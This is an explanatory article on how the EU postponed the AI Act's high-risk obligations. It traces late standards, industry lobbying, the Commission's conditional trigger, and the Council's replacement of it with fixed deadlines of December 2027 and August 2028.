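# The EU's Fixed Deadlines for High-Risk AI: How the Council Replaced the Commission's Conditional Delay

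## What are the high-risk rules, and why was their August 2026 start in doubt?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start in stages. A company's duties depend on how much harm its use of AI could cause. The law bans the most harmful uses, and the *AI Act* overview from the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring. For lower-risk uses such as chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The lowest-risk group has no duties. An estimate from when the Commission was preparing the law put this group at 85% of all AI systems, according to the Commission's answers to common questions.

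The Act places high-risk AI systems just below those it bans. A system is high-risk because of the job it does or the product it is part of. Companies may sell and use these systems only if they meet requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. These rules were due to start in August 2026, but weeks before that date the EU amended the Act and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

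### Two routes into the high-risk category

Chapter III of the Act opens with Article 6, which sets out two ways an AI system can count as high-risk (AGORA's unofficial copy, *EU AI Act*, 2024).

One way an AI system can count as high-risk is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections. The Commission gives the example of software that sorts CVs for recruiters. Classification depends on the use, so a language model that ranks job applicants is an Annex III system, but the same model writing the rejection letters probably isn't.

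A company may treat a system that falls under Annex III as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. The company decides this itself, but it must document its reasoning and register the system. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means automatically processing their personal data to evaluate them, so most CV-sorters presumably don't qualify.

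The other route runs through Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws for things like medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk on this route when two things are true: it is such a product, or works as a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body before it goes on sale. The Commission's example is the AI in robot-assisted surgery. (Annex I also has a Section B, mostly for cars, aircraft and other transport, where very little of the AI Act applies directly. Those sectors' own laws are to take over the requirements in due course.)

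### Who has to do what

Most of the weight falls on the provider, the party that develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name. Section 2 of Chapter III has the requirements for the system itself, and the provider answers for all of them:

- Article 9: run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider identifies the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them (including under foreseeable misuse), and reduces them until the remainder is acceptable.
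- Article 10: train and test the system on relevant, sufficiently representative data, and examine the data for bias.
- Article 11: write the technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and keep it up to date.
- Article 12: make the system log events automatically.
- Article 13: supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limits and the circumstances in which it may become risky.
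- Article 14: design the system so that a person can understand it, override it and stop it.
- Article 15: achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Section 3 adds duties for the provider's own organisation. The provider must have a quality management system (Article 17), with written procedures for areas such as design, testing, data handling and incident reporting, and a clear account of who is responsible for what. Before selling the AI system, it must put the system through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Section 2 requirements, then sign a declaration of conformity and affix the CE mark. It must keep the paperwork for ten years. If the provider later has reason to think the system falls short, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system.

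The deployer, which uses the system in its work, has fewer duties. An employer that buys the CV-sorter must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to someone with the competence and authority to do it, and keep the logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that the system is helping to decide about them. If the system presents a risk, the employer must stop using it and report the problem. Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use (Article 27).

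Importers and distributors mainly check that a system has the required marks and documents. Anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties.

The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems, such as hiring software and credit scoring, on 2 August 2026, and to Annex I systems, such as surgical robots, on 2 August 2027. The worry about August 2026 was therefore about Annex III systems.

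### What a harmonised standard is worth

The Section 2 requirements are hard for an engineer to apply. Data must be "sufficiently representative", accuracy must be "appropriate", and the remaining risk must be "acceptable", but an engineer can't tell from this wording how representative the data must be or how to measure it.

Under EU product law, the usual answer to this is a harmonised standard. European standards bodies write it at the Commission's request, and the Commission reviews it and lists it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Companies don't have to follow the standard, but those that do get a presumption of conformity (Article 40) with whichever requirements it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* on standards describes this as shifting the burden of proof to the authorities, who then have to show that the system fails to comply with the law.

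Without a standard, the company has the same duties but has to find its own way to meet each requirement, document it in its quality management system, and be ready to defend it. How much of a problem this is depends heavily on the kind of system, because of Article 43's rules on conformity assessment.

- For seven of the eight Annex III areas, the provider assesses its own system whether or not any standard exists. Missing standards cost it certainty, and probably money, but they don't stop it from selling.
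- For biometric systems, the provider may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards (or a substitute from the Commission, on which more in a moment). With no standards to apply, it has to go to a notified body, an independent assessor with a national authority's approval.
- For Annex I products, some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it has applied all the relevant standards. Once there is high-risk AI in the product, that option survives only if the manufacturer has also applied standards for every one of the AI Act's Section 2 requirements.

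So the missing standards were an expensive inconvenience for companies that make CV-sorting software, but closer to an obstacle for those that make face-recognition systems.

If the standards bodies miss their deadline, Article 41 lets the Commission write its own technical rules as a substitute. These "common specifications" carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. But the Commission may write them only if it doesn't expect to list a harmonised standard within a reasonable period, and that condition isn't clearly met when standards are late but still expected.

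### The standards came late

In May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, the Commission sent a request to CEN and CENELEC, two of the official European standards bodies, with a deadline of April 2025. The request was based on a draft of the law and did not match the final text, so the Commission issued a new request on 23 June 2025.

That new request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. In it, the Commission says that CEN and CENELEC had already reported "significant delays" in September 2024. The new deadline was 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks away, which seems unrealistic. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's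 research service keeps up to date, records that the standards bodies missed both dates.

Three weeks after the second deadline passed, the committee drafting the standards gave slides to officials from the member states. One slide in the file, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), shows the first standards arriving in the third or fourth quarter of 2026 and the high-risk rules starting in August 2026. It also puts the new deadline at August 2026, a year later than the Commission's decision does. The committee gave three reasons for the slow pace: the work was technically complex and the first of its kind, agreement among participants from more than 20 countries took time, and many of the experts who had joined were new to writing standards.

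Existing international standards were only partly helpful. The Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, did not match the quality management system in Article 17, so it requested a new standard.

A European standard normally goes through an enquiry, in which national members and other interested parties comment on the draft, and then a formal vote. In October 2025 the standards bodies took an emergency step to shorten this process. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that does well in the enquiry can skip the vote, and the comments are left for the next version. This presumably saves months, but the first edition is published with known complaints unresolved.

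One harmonised standard has come out since. CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286, on quality management, in June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July, three days before the original start date. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), it took legal effect only on 14 October 2026, after the Commission had listed it in the Official Journal. The Parliament's researchers therefore date the standard to October.

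EN 18286 supports Article 17, which is about how a provider organises its work. The standards for the system itself, which would define words like "appropriate", were still in development when the Parliament's researchers updated their timeline on 21 October. A draft on logging, part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for enquiry in May 2026. DIN, the German standards institute, listed the draft on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), as open for public comment in Germany until 11 November. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 publications from the drafting committee and 35 more in development, but the 18 include technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists, so the number is a poor guide to how much of the Act they cover.

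### Missing authorities and late guidelines

Standards were the largest of three gaps. Each member state has to name a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the notified bodies, and a market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported that several member states had not yet designated their enforcement bodies in early 2026. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that moved the dates, cites both the late standards and the late national arrangements as causes of a compliance burden "heavier than expected".

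For biometric systems, the two delays made each other worse. Without standards, a provider needs a notified body, and a country without a notifying authority can't approve one. The provider may use a notified body from another member state, but this helps only if enough other states are ready.

The remaining gap was guidance on Article 6 itself. Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines on classifying systems by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. The Commission missed the deadline because officials wanted more time to work through the feedback they had received. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, less than eleven weeks before the rules were to start. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, and the newsletter EU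 AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version. The draft is not binding, but national authorities will probably use it to interpret Article 6.

This delay may have affected the most companies. A provider that relies on the exemption from Annex III risks misreading phrases like "narrow procedural task", and a firm that can't tell whether its product is high-risk doesn't know whether it needs the standards or a notified body.

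Some of the supporting material is still unfinished. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the template deployers will have to use for the fundamental rights impact assessment is a draft, open for feedback until 15 January 2027.

Delays to the standards, the authorities and the guidelines did not move the start date, because it was set in the Act and only another EU law could change it. The Commission proposes such a law. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the national governments, then each decide what changes they want. The law passes only when both adopt the same text, which they usually negotiate with the Commission in what is called a trilogue. The presidency of the Council rotates among the member states every six months, and the country holding it chairs most of the Council's meetings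 and negotiates with the Parliament on the Council's behalf.

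## Who asked for a delay, and what did the Commission propose?

Poland held the Council presidency in the first half of 2025 and used it to push for a delay. At a ministers' meeting in Luxembourg on 6 June, the Polish secretary of state for digital affairs, Dariusz Standerski, promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism that would postpone some AI Act duties. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, did not rule out a delay, as Agence Europe reported in *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*.

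Trade associations were already proposing their own delays. DIGITALEUROPE, which represents the digital industry in Brussels, had published its *Digital simplification package* (2025) two days before the ministers met. It proposed that each high-risk requirement start 12 months after the relevant standard was published, with no final deadline. If a standard never appeared, the requirement would presumably never apply. DIGITALEUROPE also wanted to abolish common specifications, the Commission's substitute for late standards, because it thought the possibility of a substitute discouraged companies from working on the standards themselves.

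Together, those two changes would have made the law's start date depend on how quickly the standards process moved. DIGITALEUROPE calls that process a shared responsibility of industry and the Commission, so companies would have had some influence over their own start date and a reason to delay the standards.

Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, asked for a plain postponement of at least 24 months.

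### The chief executives' letter

The best-known request was a letter, made public on 3 July 2025, from the heads of more than forty European companies to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, Virkkunen and two other commissioners. Its subject line was "Stop the Clock". RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* lists 50 signatories, of which 46 are companies and the rest are associations or coalitions. They include Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Mistral, Philips and TotalEnergies. Some press reports named Siemens, but the signatory was Siemens Energy, a separate company. The signatories came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, which Silicon Canals describes as a coalition of over 120 industrial leaders and AI innovators.

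The executives urged the Commission "to propose a two-year ‘clock-stop’". *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reports that they wanted it to cover both the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT. The general-purpose duties were then a month away, and the first high-risk duties thirteen months away. A two-year pause would have delayed the rules for Annex III systems until August 2028.

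They said they supported the aims of the Act, but complained that EU rules were "unclear, overlapping, and increasingly complex", that guidelines and standards were still in development, and that going ahead would make it harder for European companies to compete globally. They argued that a pause would give companies time to implement the rules and give the EU time to simplify them. These two purposes conflict somewhat, because companies waiting for a standard need the law to stay the same while they prepare, and have good reason to put off preparing if they expect a simpler law next year.

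The signatories also had very different amounts at stake. Personio sells HR software, which is squarely in Annex III if it ranks job applicants. Philips makes medical devices, and Mistral trains general-purpose models. Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, on the other hand, build products in Section B of Annex I, where very little of the Act applies directly, so their aircraft and cars had little riding on August 2026. (They do hire people, though.)

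The American companies Alphabet and Meta were also among those that had urged the Commission to delay the Act by years, according to *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules*, a Reuters report carried by Citizen Digital. The US government was hostile to the rules as well. Vice President JD Vance had attacked "excessive" EU regulation in February, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025).

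### The Commission's refusal

The Commission answered on 4 July, the day after the letter came out. At the midday press briefing, a Bloomberg reporter asked when it would decide on the calls for a delay, and spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that there was "no stop the clock" and "no pause". Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) presented this as a rejection of pressure from companies and several EU countries.

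In the transcript, the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), the refusal looks narrower than it did in the headlines. Regnier gave a legal reason, saying that the Parliament and the Council had written the deadlines into law, that the Commission's job was to enforce that law, and that it could do very little about the dates. This is correct but incomplete, because the executives had asked for a proposal to amend the law.

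Regnier also mentioned a "simplification omnibus" coming later in the year ("omnibus" is the Brussels word for a bill that makes many amendments at once). Another reporter then brought up an interview Virkkunen had given to Politico that week. According to the reporter, she had said the Commission would decide the following month whether to stop the clock, depending on the standards, and that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. Regnier did not contradict this. He said the standards would be ready when they were ready.

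On 4 July the Commission refused to ignore the existing dates, but left open whether it would try to change them. MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) reported that in June the Commission had said it was open to a pause if the compliance tools were late. The campaign's opponents did not treat the refusal as final either. EDRi's *European Commission must champion the AI Act amidst simplification pressure* (2025) describes how 52 experts, academics and organisations wrote to the Commission on 9 July to argue against any delay.

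The Commission collected views on its planned omnibus through a call for evidence, which ran from 16 September to 14 October and drew 513 responses. A separate panel of small and medium-sized firms drew 106. On the last day of the call, the European AI Forum (2025), an association that had signed the July letter, published a paper arguing that the standards were unlikely to be ready in time.

Smaller firms campaigned separately. In *Help Europe Lead in AI*, a joint letter to von der Leyen and Virkkunen, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance asked for a delay until at least August 2027, and no less than six months after all the standards, guidance and regulatory sandboxes (test environments that an authority supervises) were working. The alliance counted 15 published standards out of 45, one member state with a working sandbox and eight with a market surveillance authority. It argued that a large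 company can pay lawyers to work out what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is, while a small one has to wait for the standard or guess. This seems to me the strongest case for a delay that anyone in business made, though it applies to only some of the companies that wanted one.

### What the Commission would have to decide

The Commission published the Digital Omnibus on AI, COM(2025) 836, on 19 November 2025. It proposed that the high-risk rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III start after the Commission adopted a decision "confirming that adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The rules would apply to Annex III systems six months after the decision and to Annex I systems twelve months after it. If the Commission never took a decision, the Annex III rules would still start on 2 December 2027, and the Annex I rules eight months later, on 2 August 2028. The Commission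 therefore proposed neither the two-year pause nor the open-ended wait for standards.

The proposed article did not define "adequate". The closest thing to a definition was in recital 22 of the explanatory preamble, where the Commission wrote that the measures "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines. Under that wording, the Commission could arguably have started the countdown to the high-risk rules on the basis of its own guidelines alone.

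The same recital gave as one reason for the delay that national authorities were being set up late, but it did not list working authorities among the measures. The Commission could therefore have started the countdown to the deadlines while some countries still had nobody to enforce the rules or approve a notified body.

Member state officials sent the Commission written questions, which it answered on 15 December. The European Commission's slides, *AI Omnibus* (2025), give a better idea of how it meant to use the trigger. It said that its requests to the standards bodies covered every aspect of the rules for which it thought support tools were necessary, and that it would write guidelines to fill in for the most delayed standards. This suggests that the Commission planned to have a standard or a substitute for each requirement, but the proposed article would not have obliged it to do so.

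The officials also asked why the Commission should do this by a simple decision of its own. The Commission replied that it would only be confirming that the tools were available, not setting the start date. This somewhat understates its role, because the start date followed automatically from the day the Commission chose to give that confirmation.

### Why a trigger at all?

In its consultations, the Commission had heard about the late standards, guidance and national authorities. Those are reasons for moving the dates, but they don't by themselves explain the trigger, which the officials also asked about.

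The Commission answered that the original timetable was based on a wrong estimate of how long the preparations would take. It argued that tying the start to when the tools were ready would avoid repeating the mistake, and that setting latest dates would keep the timing predictable. The gap between the two groups of systems was deliberate, since the Act had always given Annex I products longer.

The Commission had not compared the trigger with simply moving the dates. It did no impact assessment for the proposal, saying the amendments were "technical in nature" and left no policy options to compare meaningfully. But moving the dates was an obvious option, and the member states raised it within a month. The Commission estimated that all the amendments in the omnibus together would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million, but this figure doesn't show how much the delay alone would save.

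Delaying Section 1 of Chapter III also delays Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, so no system legally counts as high-risk until that section applies. Other parts of the Act that depend on the definition, such as the right to an explanation in Article 86, could be in force in the meantime but have nothing to apply to. The Commission confirmed this reading in December.

### Working out the dates

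Let D be the day on which the Commission adopts its decision. The rule was then:

- Annex III duties start on the earlier of D + 6 months and 2 December 2027.
- Annex I duties start on the earlier of D + 12 months and 2 August 2028.

If the Commission had decided on 2 February 2027, hiring software and other Annex III systems would have had to comply six months later, on 2 August 2027, four months before their latest date of 2 December 2027. Annex I products would have had to comply twelve months after the decision, on 2 February 2028, six months before their latest date.

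If the Commission had decided on 2 September 2027, adding six months would have given 2 March 2028 and adding twelve would have given 2 September 2028. Both fall after the proposal's latest dates, so those latest dates would have applied regardless of the decision.

A decision would have stopped affecting the date for Annex III systems after 2 June 2027, six months before the latest date of 2 December 2027. For Annex I systems, the cutoff was 2 August 2027, twelve months before the latest date of 2 August 2028. In its slides, the Commission mentions only the June date and says a decision after it would no longer make sense. That is true for Annex III, but a decision in June or July 2027 would still have brought the Annex I date forward by up to two months.

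Because the Commission's formula used the earlier of two dates, the trigger could shorten the delay but never lengthen it. The DIGITAL SME Alliance had asked for the rules to start on the later of August 2027 and six months after the tools were ready. If a standard had still been missing in 2028, the alliance's version would have kept the rules from applying, while the Commission's would have started the Annex III rules in December 2027 anyway.

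The officials noticed this and asked what would happen if the standards weren't ready by then. The Commission said that its guidelines would bridge the gap, and that standards are voluntary, so providers can comply without them. The second point is correct, but it also applied to August 2026, and the Commission had justified the whole delay by saying that starting without standards and guidance would cost companies too much. Its answer therefore depends on the guidelines being good enough and on time.

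### Did the lobbying work?

Between July and November, the Commission changed its position on a delay. In the Council of the EU's *AI Omnibus* (2025), a discussion note for national officials, Denmark, which held the presidency by then, wrote on 10 December that it meant to move quickly on the delay because the Commission, member states and European companies wanted it to. Daniel Abbou, president of the European AI Forum, welcomed the Commission's proposal as a response to a long-standing demand from start-ups.

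None of this shows that the campaign caused the proposal. Abbou had an interest in saying it did, and the Danish note explains why the presidency was in a hurry, not why the Commission made the proposal. The late standards were another obvious cause.

The evidence is mixed on whether lobbying shaped the proposal. In June, DIGITALEUROPE suggested linking the start date to the standards, and by early July Virkkunen was talking about something similar. But the executives had asked for a two-year delay, and the proposal allowed at most 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 for Annex I. The duties for general-purpose models had started on schedule in August 2025. The Commission also kept common specifications, which DIGITALEUROPE wanted to abolish, and included them among the measures that could trigger the start date. I suspect the late standards would have forced some delay anyway and the lobbying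 made it easier to propose one, but this rests on timing and resemblance, which are weak evidence.

### Business liked the delay better than the trigger

The first reactions were favorable. On the day of the proposal, DIGITALEUROPE (2025) called the delays necessary and well timed. Complaints followed once people had studied how the delay would work.

The clearest of them is in AFME's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a January paper from the association for Europe's wholesale financial markets. AFME wanted "a fixed delay to 2 December 2027" in place of the trigger. Its members were already working towards August 2026 and needed to know what to plan for. AFME also thought six months was far too short for such technical work, and it feared "multiple unknown compliance deadlines" because the Commission planned to publish its guidelines in at least two batches.

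That last fear looks mistaken. The countdown would have started with the Commission's decision, not when each guideline was published, and the proposal provided for one decision covering all three sections. DIGITALEUROPE's plan from June 2025, with a separate date for every standard, would have produced multiple deadlines. But even a single unknown deadline would have been awkward for a bank, because the rules might have started at any point up to December 2027, with perhaps only six months' notice. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* likewise called the start date a "moving target" for businesses, though it went too far in suggesting that they had no firm date at all, since they could rely on the latest dates in the proposal.

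AFME's own proposal was partly conditional, because it asked for a further extension if the standards and guidelines were not complete by the end of 2026. Most of the standards were still in draft that October, so the extension would almost certainly have applied, and companies would again have been waiting for a new date.

Business groups disagreed about how much notice companies need. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small firms, said in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* that companies needed six months to read the standards, test their systems and make changes. DIGITALEUROPE said they needed at least twelve. It's odd that the firms with the fewest staff asked for the least time. Neither group offered much evidence for its number.

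In June 2025, DIGITALEUROPE wanted a start date with no outer limit. By February 2026, it was asking the EU to recognise December 2027 and August 2028 as the default deadlines. Its *AI omnibus* (2026) still called the link to standards "conceptually sound", but objected that the trigger made important dates depend on the Commission's assessment.

DIGITALEUROPE's more urgent worry was that the delay would not pass in time. The delay was part of a larger bill, and if the Parliament and the Council had not agreed on all of it by 2 August 2026, the original rules would have started on that day. DIGITALEUROPE pointed out that an EU law had taken about 20 months on average in the previous parliamentary term, and that the AI Act took 39. It wanted the delay in a separate bill that could pass quickly, so that legislators could take as long as they needed to negotiate the rest. AFME also asked for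 a separate bill.

On 12 March 2026 DIGITALEUROPE repeated the request with 47 other associations, from carmakers to the pharmaceutical industry. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) cites a precedent from 2025, when the Commission proposed a stand-alone delay to EU sustainability reporting rules in February and the Parliament approved it on 3 April. It also puts the initial cost of compliance for a small firm with a high-risk system at up to €319,000, according to the Commission, or €600,000, according to a study by the German AI Association, which had signed the July letter. The associations asked for a postponement and for lighter treatment of industrial products, and did not mention the trigger.

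## Why did the Council choose fixed dates, and how did they become law?

Governments first had to take a position on the Commission's trigger at the December meeting where the Commission defended it. Denmark, which still held the presidency, had sent round four options in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025). Governments could back the trigger as proposed, back it but give member states more say over whether the support measures were adequate, ask for dates that didn't depend on support measures, or suggest something else.

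In its slides for the meeting (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII*, 2025), the Commission argued that its decision to start the high-risk rules would be neither a delegated act, which the Parliament or the Council can block, nor an implementing act, on which a committee of national officials normally votes. The decision would have escaped both checks, which gave governments a reason to want more say.

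Bulgaria chose the trigger that gave governments a stronger role. It accepted the rest of the mechanism, including the latest dates, in its reply (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)*, 2026). It also defended the earlier start for Annex III systems, saying these depend less on standards and outside assessment than Annex I products do.

### Cyprus dropped the trigger in its first draft

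Cyprus took over the Council presidency in January 2026. It wanted a negotiating mandate by March or April, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council launches technical work on simplifying AI Act*. The mandate is the position that the Council takes into talks with the Parliament. To get one, a presidency writes its own version of the Commission's proposal, called a compromise text, and revises it until enough governments support it.

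The first compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), already had no conditional trigger. The Austrian parliament's register dates it to 22 January. In the accompanying note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026), Cyprus proposed to start the Annex III rules on 2 December 2027 and the Annex I rules on 2 August 2028 "in the interest of legal certainty and predictability for the market", and gave no other reason there. On 26 January, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU countries edge toward fixed AI Act legal deadlines* that the text removed the Commission's ability to start the duties early.

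Cyprus never brought the trigger back. A Council of the EU note of 13 February lists no change to the dates in the second draft, only a new preamble sentence on the importance of having support tools on time. The third draft, of 5 March, also kept the dates, according to Stieffatre's *EU27 refines position in third draft proposal on revision of AI Act*.

The third draft did change some related deadlines. According to a Council of the EU note of 6 March, Cyprus gave national authorities until 2 December 2027 to set up their regulatory sandboxes, as Hungary and Italy had asked. It also moved the Commission's deadline for guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale from 2 December 2027 to 2 September 2027. Under the second draft, that guidance would have been due on the day the first high-risk rules began to apply.

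### What the governments said

The governments' own reasons are in a European Union working paper of 5 March, which collects comments from 21 member states on the second draft. The trigger had been removed from the text six weeks earlier, so the comments are better evidence of why governments accepted fixed dates than of why Cyprus proposed them. However, Cyprus had based its first draft on earlier feedback from member states, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council puts brakes on Commission’s ambitions to simplify AI Act*.

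Germany gave the fullest argument. It agreed with the Commission that support measures, above all harmonised standards, were essential, and it supported the proposal's direction in principle. But it said the trigger risked adding complexity and prolonging uncertainty, and that companies could prepare properly only with fixed, predictable extensions. If the trigger survived, Germany wanted criteria for judging whether the support measures were adequate and a stronger role for the member states, because their authorities supervise high-risk systems. Under the trigger, those authorities would have had to be ready on a date the Commission chose.

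Germany also wanted a shorter delay for Annex III systems. It asked for 12 months for both groups, which would have started the Annex III rules on 2 August 2027, four months before Cyprus's date, and the Annex I rules on the same date Cyprus had proposed.

Ireland considered fixed extensions essential for legal certainty. Estonia wanted deadlines to be "clear and fixed, rather than flexible", though it described its comments as initial and subject to scrutiny by its parliament. Denmark supported the fixed dates and wanted governments to agree on them as quickly as possible. Sweden and Hungary also backed them, without saying why.

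Denmark and Estonia saw that setting a fixed date would not get the guidance published. Article 6(5) requires the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, but it is in one of the sections that the Council was about to delay. Denmark pointed out that the draft therefore seemed to postpone the guidelines along with the rules they were meant to explain. It wanted the guidelines published at least six months before the rules started to apply.

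Estonia went further and proposed adding a sentence to Article 113, which sets the Act's start dates. The sentence would have required the Commission to provide standards, common specifications and guidelines early enough for companies to adjust before the new deadlines. This would have put the duty in the binding part of the law, but Estonia did not suggest what should happen if the Commission failed. It would also have made the Commission responsible for providing standards that the standards bodies write.

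Press coverage of the earlier round of comments is less reliable on this point. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* reports that Bulgaria, Germany, Denmark and Finland favoured "maintaining the original timetable". But Bulgaria had told the Council in December that an extension was necessary, and Germany and Denmark both supported one in their February comments. The article does indicate how far apart governments were on the length of the delay, with Greece suggesting December 2027 for all high-risk systems and the Czech Republic August 2028.

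### Austria's alternative

Austria wanted the requirements to apply as planned and only the penalties to be delayed. It proposed rewriting Article 113 so that the new dates applied to sanctions for breaking the high-risk rules. Under this proposal, market surveillance authorities could give companies guidance or ask them to correct problems before those dates, but could not fine them. Austria said its concerns about protecting citizens and consumers remained unresolved.

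This would have helped with the largest group of Annex III systems. For a company that assesses its own CV-sorting software, the main risk is that an authority later disagrees with its reading of the requirements. Without fines, that mistake would cost much less. Job applicants would have had the protections from August 2026.

Austria's plan would have worked less well for biometric systems. Providers of face-recognition software would still have needed a notified body, which suspending fines would not have provided. The plan also depended on working authorities to give the guidance, and several countries had not designated theirs. Exceptions could have addressed these problems, but Austria's comment includes none.

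The options differed mainly in what they did to Annex III systems:

| Option | Annex III systems | Annex I systems |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's proposal | 6 months after its decision, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 12 months after its decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Germany | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Austria | Duties on 2 August 2026, penalties from 2 December 2027 | Duties on 2 August 2027, penalties from 2 August 2028 |
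| Cyprus's drafts and the final law | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### What changed when the trigger went

Cyprus's fixed dates were the latest start dates allowed under the Commission's proposal, with the condition removed. The Council therefore kept the maximum delay but removed the possibility of an earlier start, and with it the Commission's discretion over when the rules would begin.

Any estimate of how much earlier the rules might have started under the Commission's proposal is a guess. If the trigger had become law when the omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the Commission had taken its decision that day, the Annex III rules would have started on 27 January 2027. Nobody had reason to expect such a quick decision. The Commission hoped to finish its classification guidelines at the end of 2026, and a decision then would have brought the Annex III rules forward by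 about five months and the Annex I rules by about seven. But most of the standards were still in draft that autumn, and the Commission had told governments that it would write guidelines to fill in for the most delayed ones, which would probably have taken until well into 2027. The Council's fixed dates therefore delayed protection by a few months at most, and quite possibly not at all.

The fixed dates gave companies a deadline they could budget for. A provider of hiring software, for example, had more than 16 months from the law's publication, whereas the Commission's conditional delay could have given it as little as six months' notice.

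Fixed dates also removed a reason to delay the standards. Under the trigger, as under DIGITALEUROPE's plan, slow work on the standards could have postponed the rules, though only until the latest dates. With fixed dates, a late standard only leaves companies less time to prepare. But the Commission has less reason to hurry, because finishing its guidelines early no longer brings the rules forward. This makes the Danish and Estonian worry about late support more serious than it would have been under the trigger.

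### The Parliament agreed on the dates, and the talks failed anyway

The Council adopted its mandate on 13 March 2026, according to the EU's parliamentary research service. In a press release reposted by the transatlantic chamber of commerce EACCNY, Cyprus promised companies "greater legal certainty". The Parliament adopted its position on 26 March, with the same two dates and no trigger. The law firm A&O Shearman listed the dates among the points the two institutions already agreed on when the trilogue began.

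The negotiators had hoped to finish on 28 April, but that meeting ended without a deal. They disagreed about how much of the AI Act should apply to Annex I products, which already have their own EU safety laws. Industry had been pressing for lighter treatment of these products. The start date for every high-risk system now depended on settling this dispute, because the delay was in the same bill. DIGITALEUROPE and AFME had warned of this risk when they asked for the delay to have a separate bill.

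Negotiators reached a deal shortly after 4 a.m. on 7 May, according to Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026). The German government had hoped for more improvements but intended to approve the result. Member states' ambassadors confirmed the text on 13 May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026).

### Machinery moved to its own law

The settlement included taking machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. KAN, a German body that works on occupational safety and standards, says in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that this change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

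The omnibus moves the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I, where the high-risk requirements apply directly, to Section B, which already covers cars and aircraft. A manufacturer that builds AI into an industrial robot's safety system will therefore get its AI requirements from the Machinery Regulation.

Those requirements don't exist yet. The Commission must add them to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts that are to apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own rules start for other Annex I products. The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards where they cover the same requirement.

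Other products remain in Section A, but some of their duties may be reduced. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must identify where a product law already gives at least equivalent protection and limit the overlapping AI Act duty there. In a statement that the Council of the EU (2026) recorded at adoption, the Commission supported this and said the deal was consistent with its plan to revise the medical device rules.

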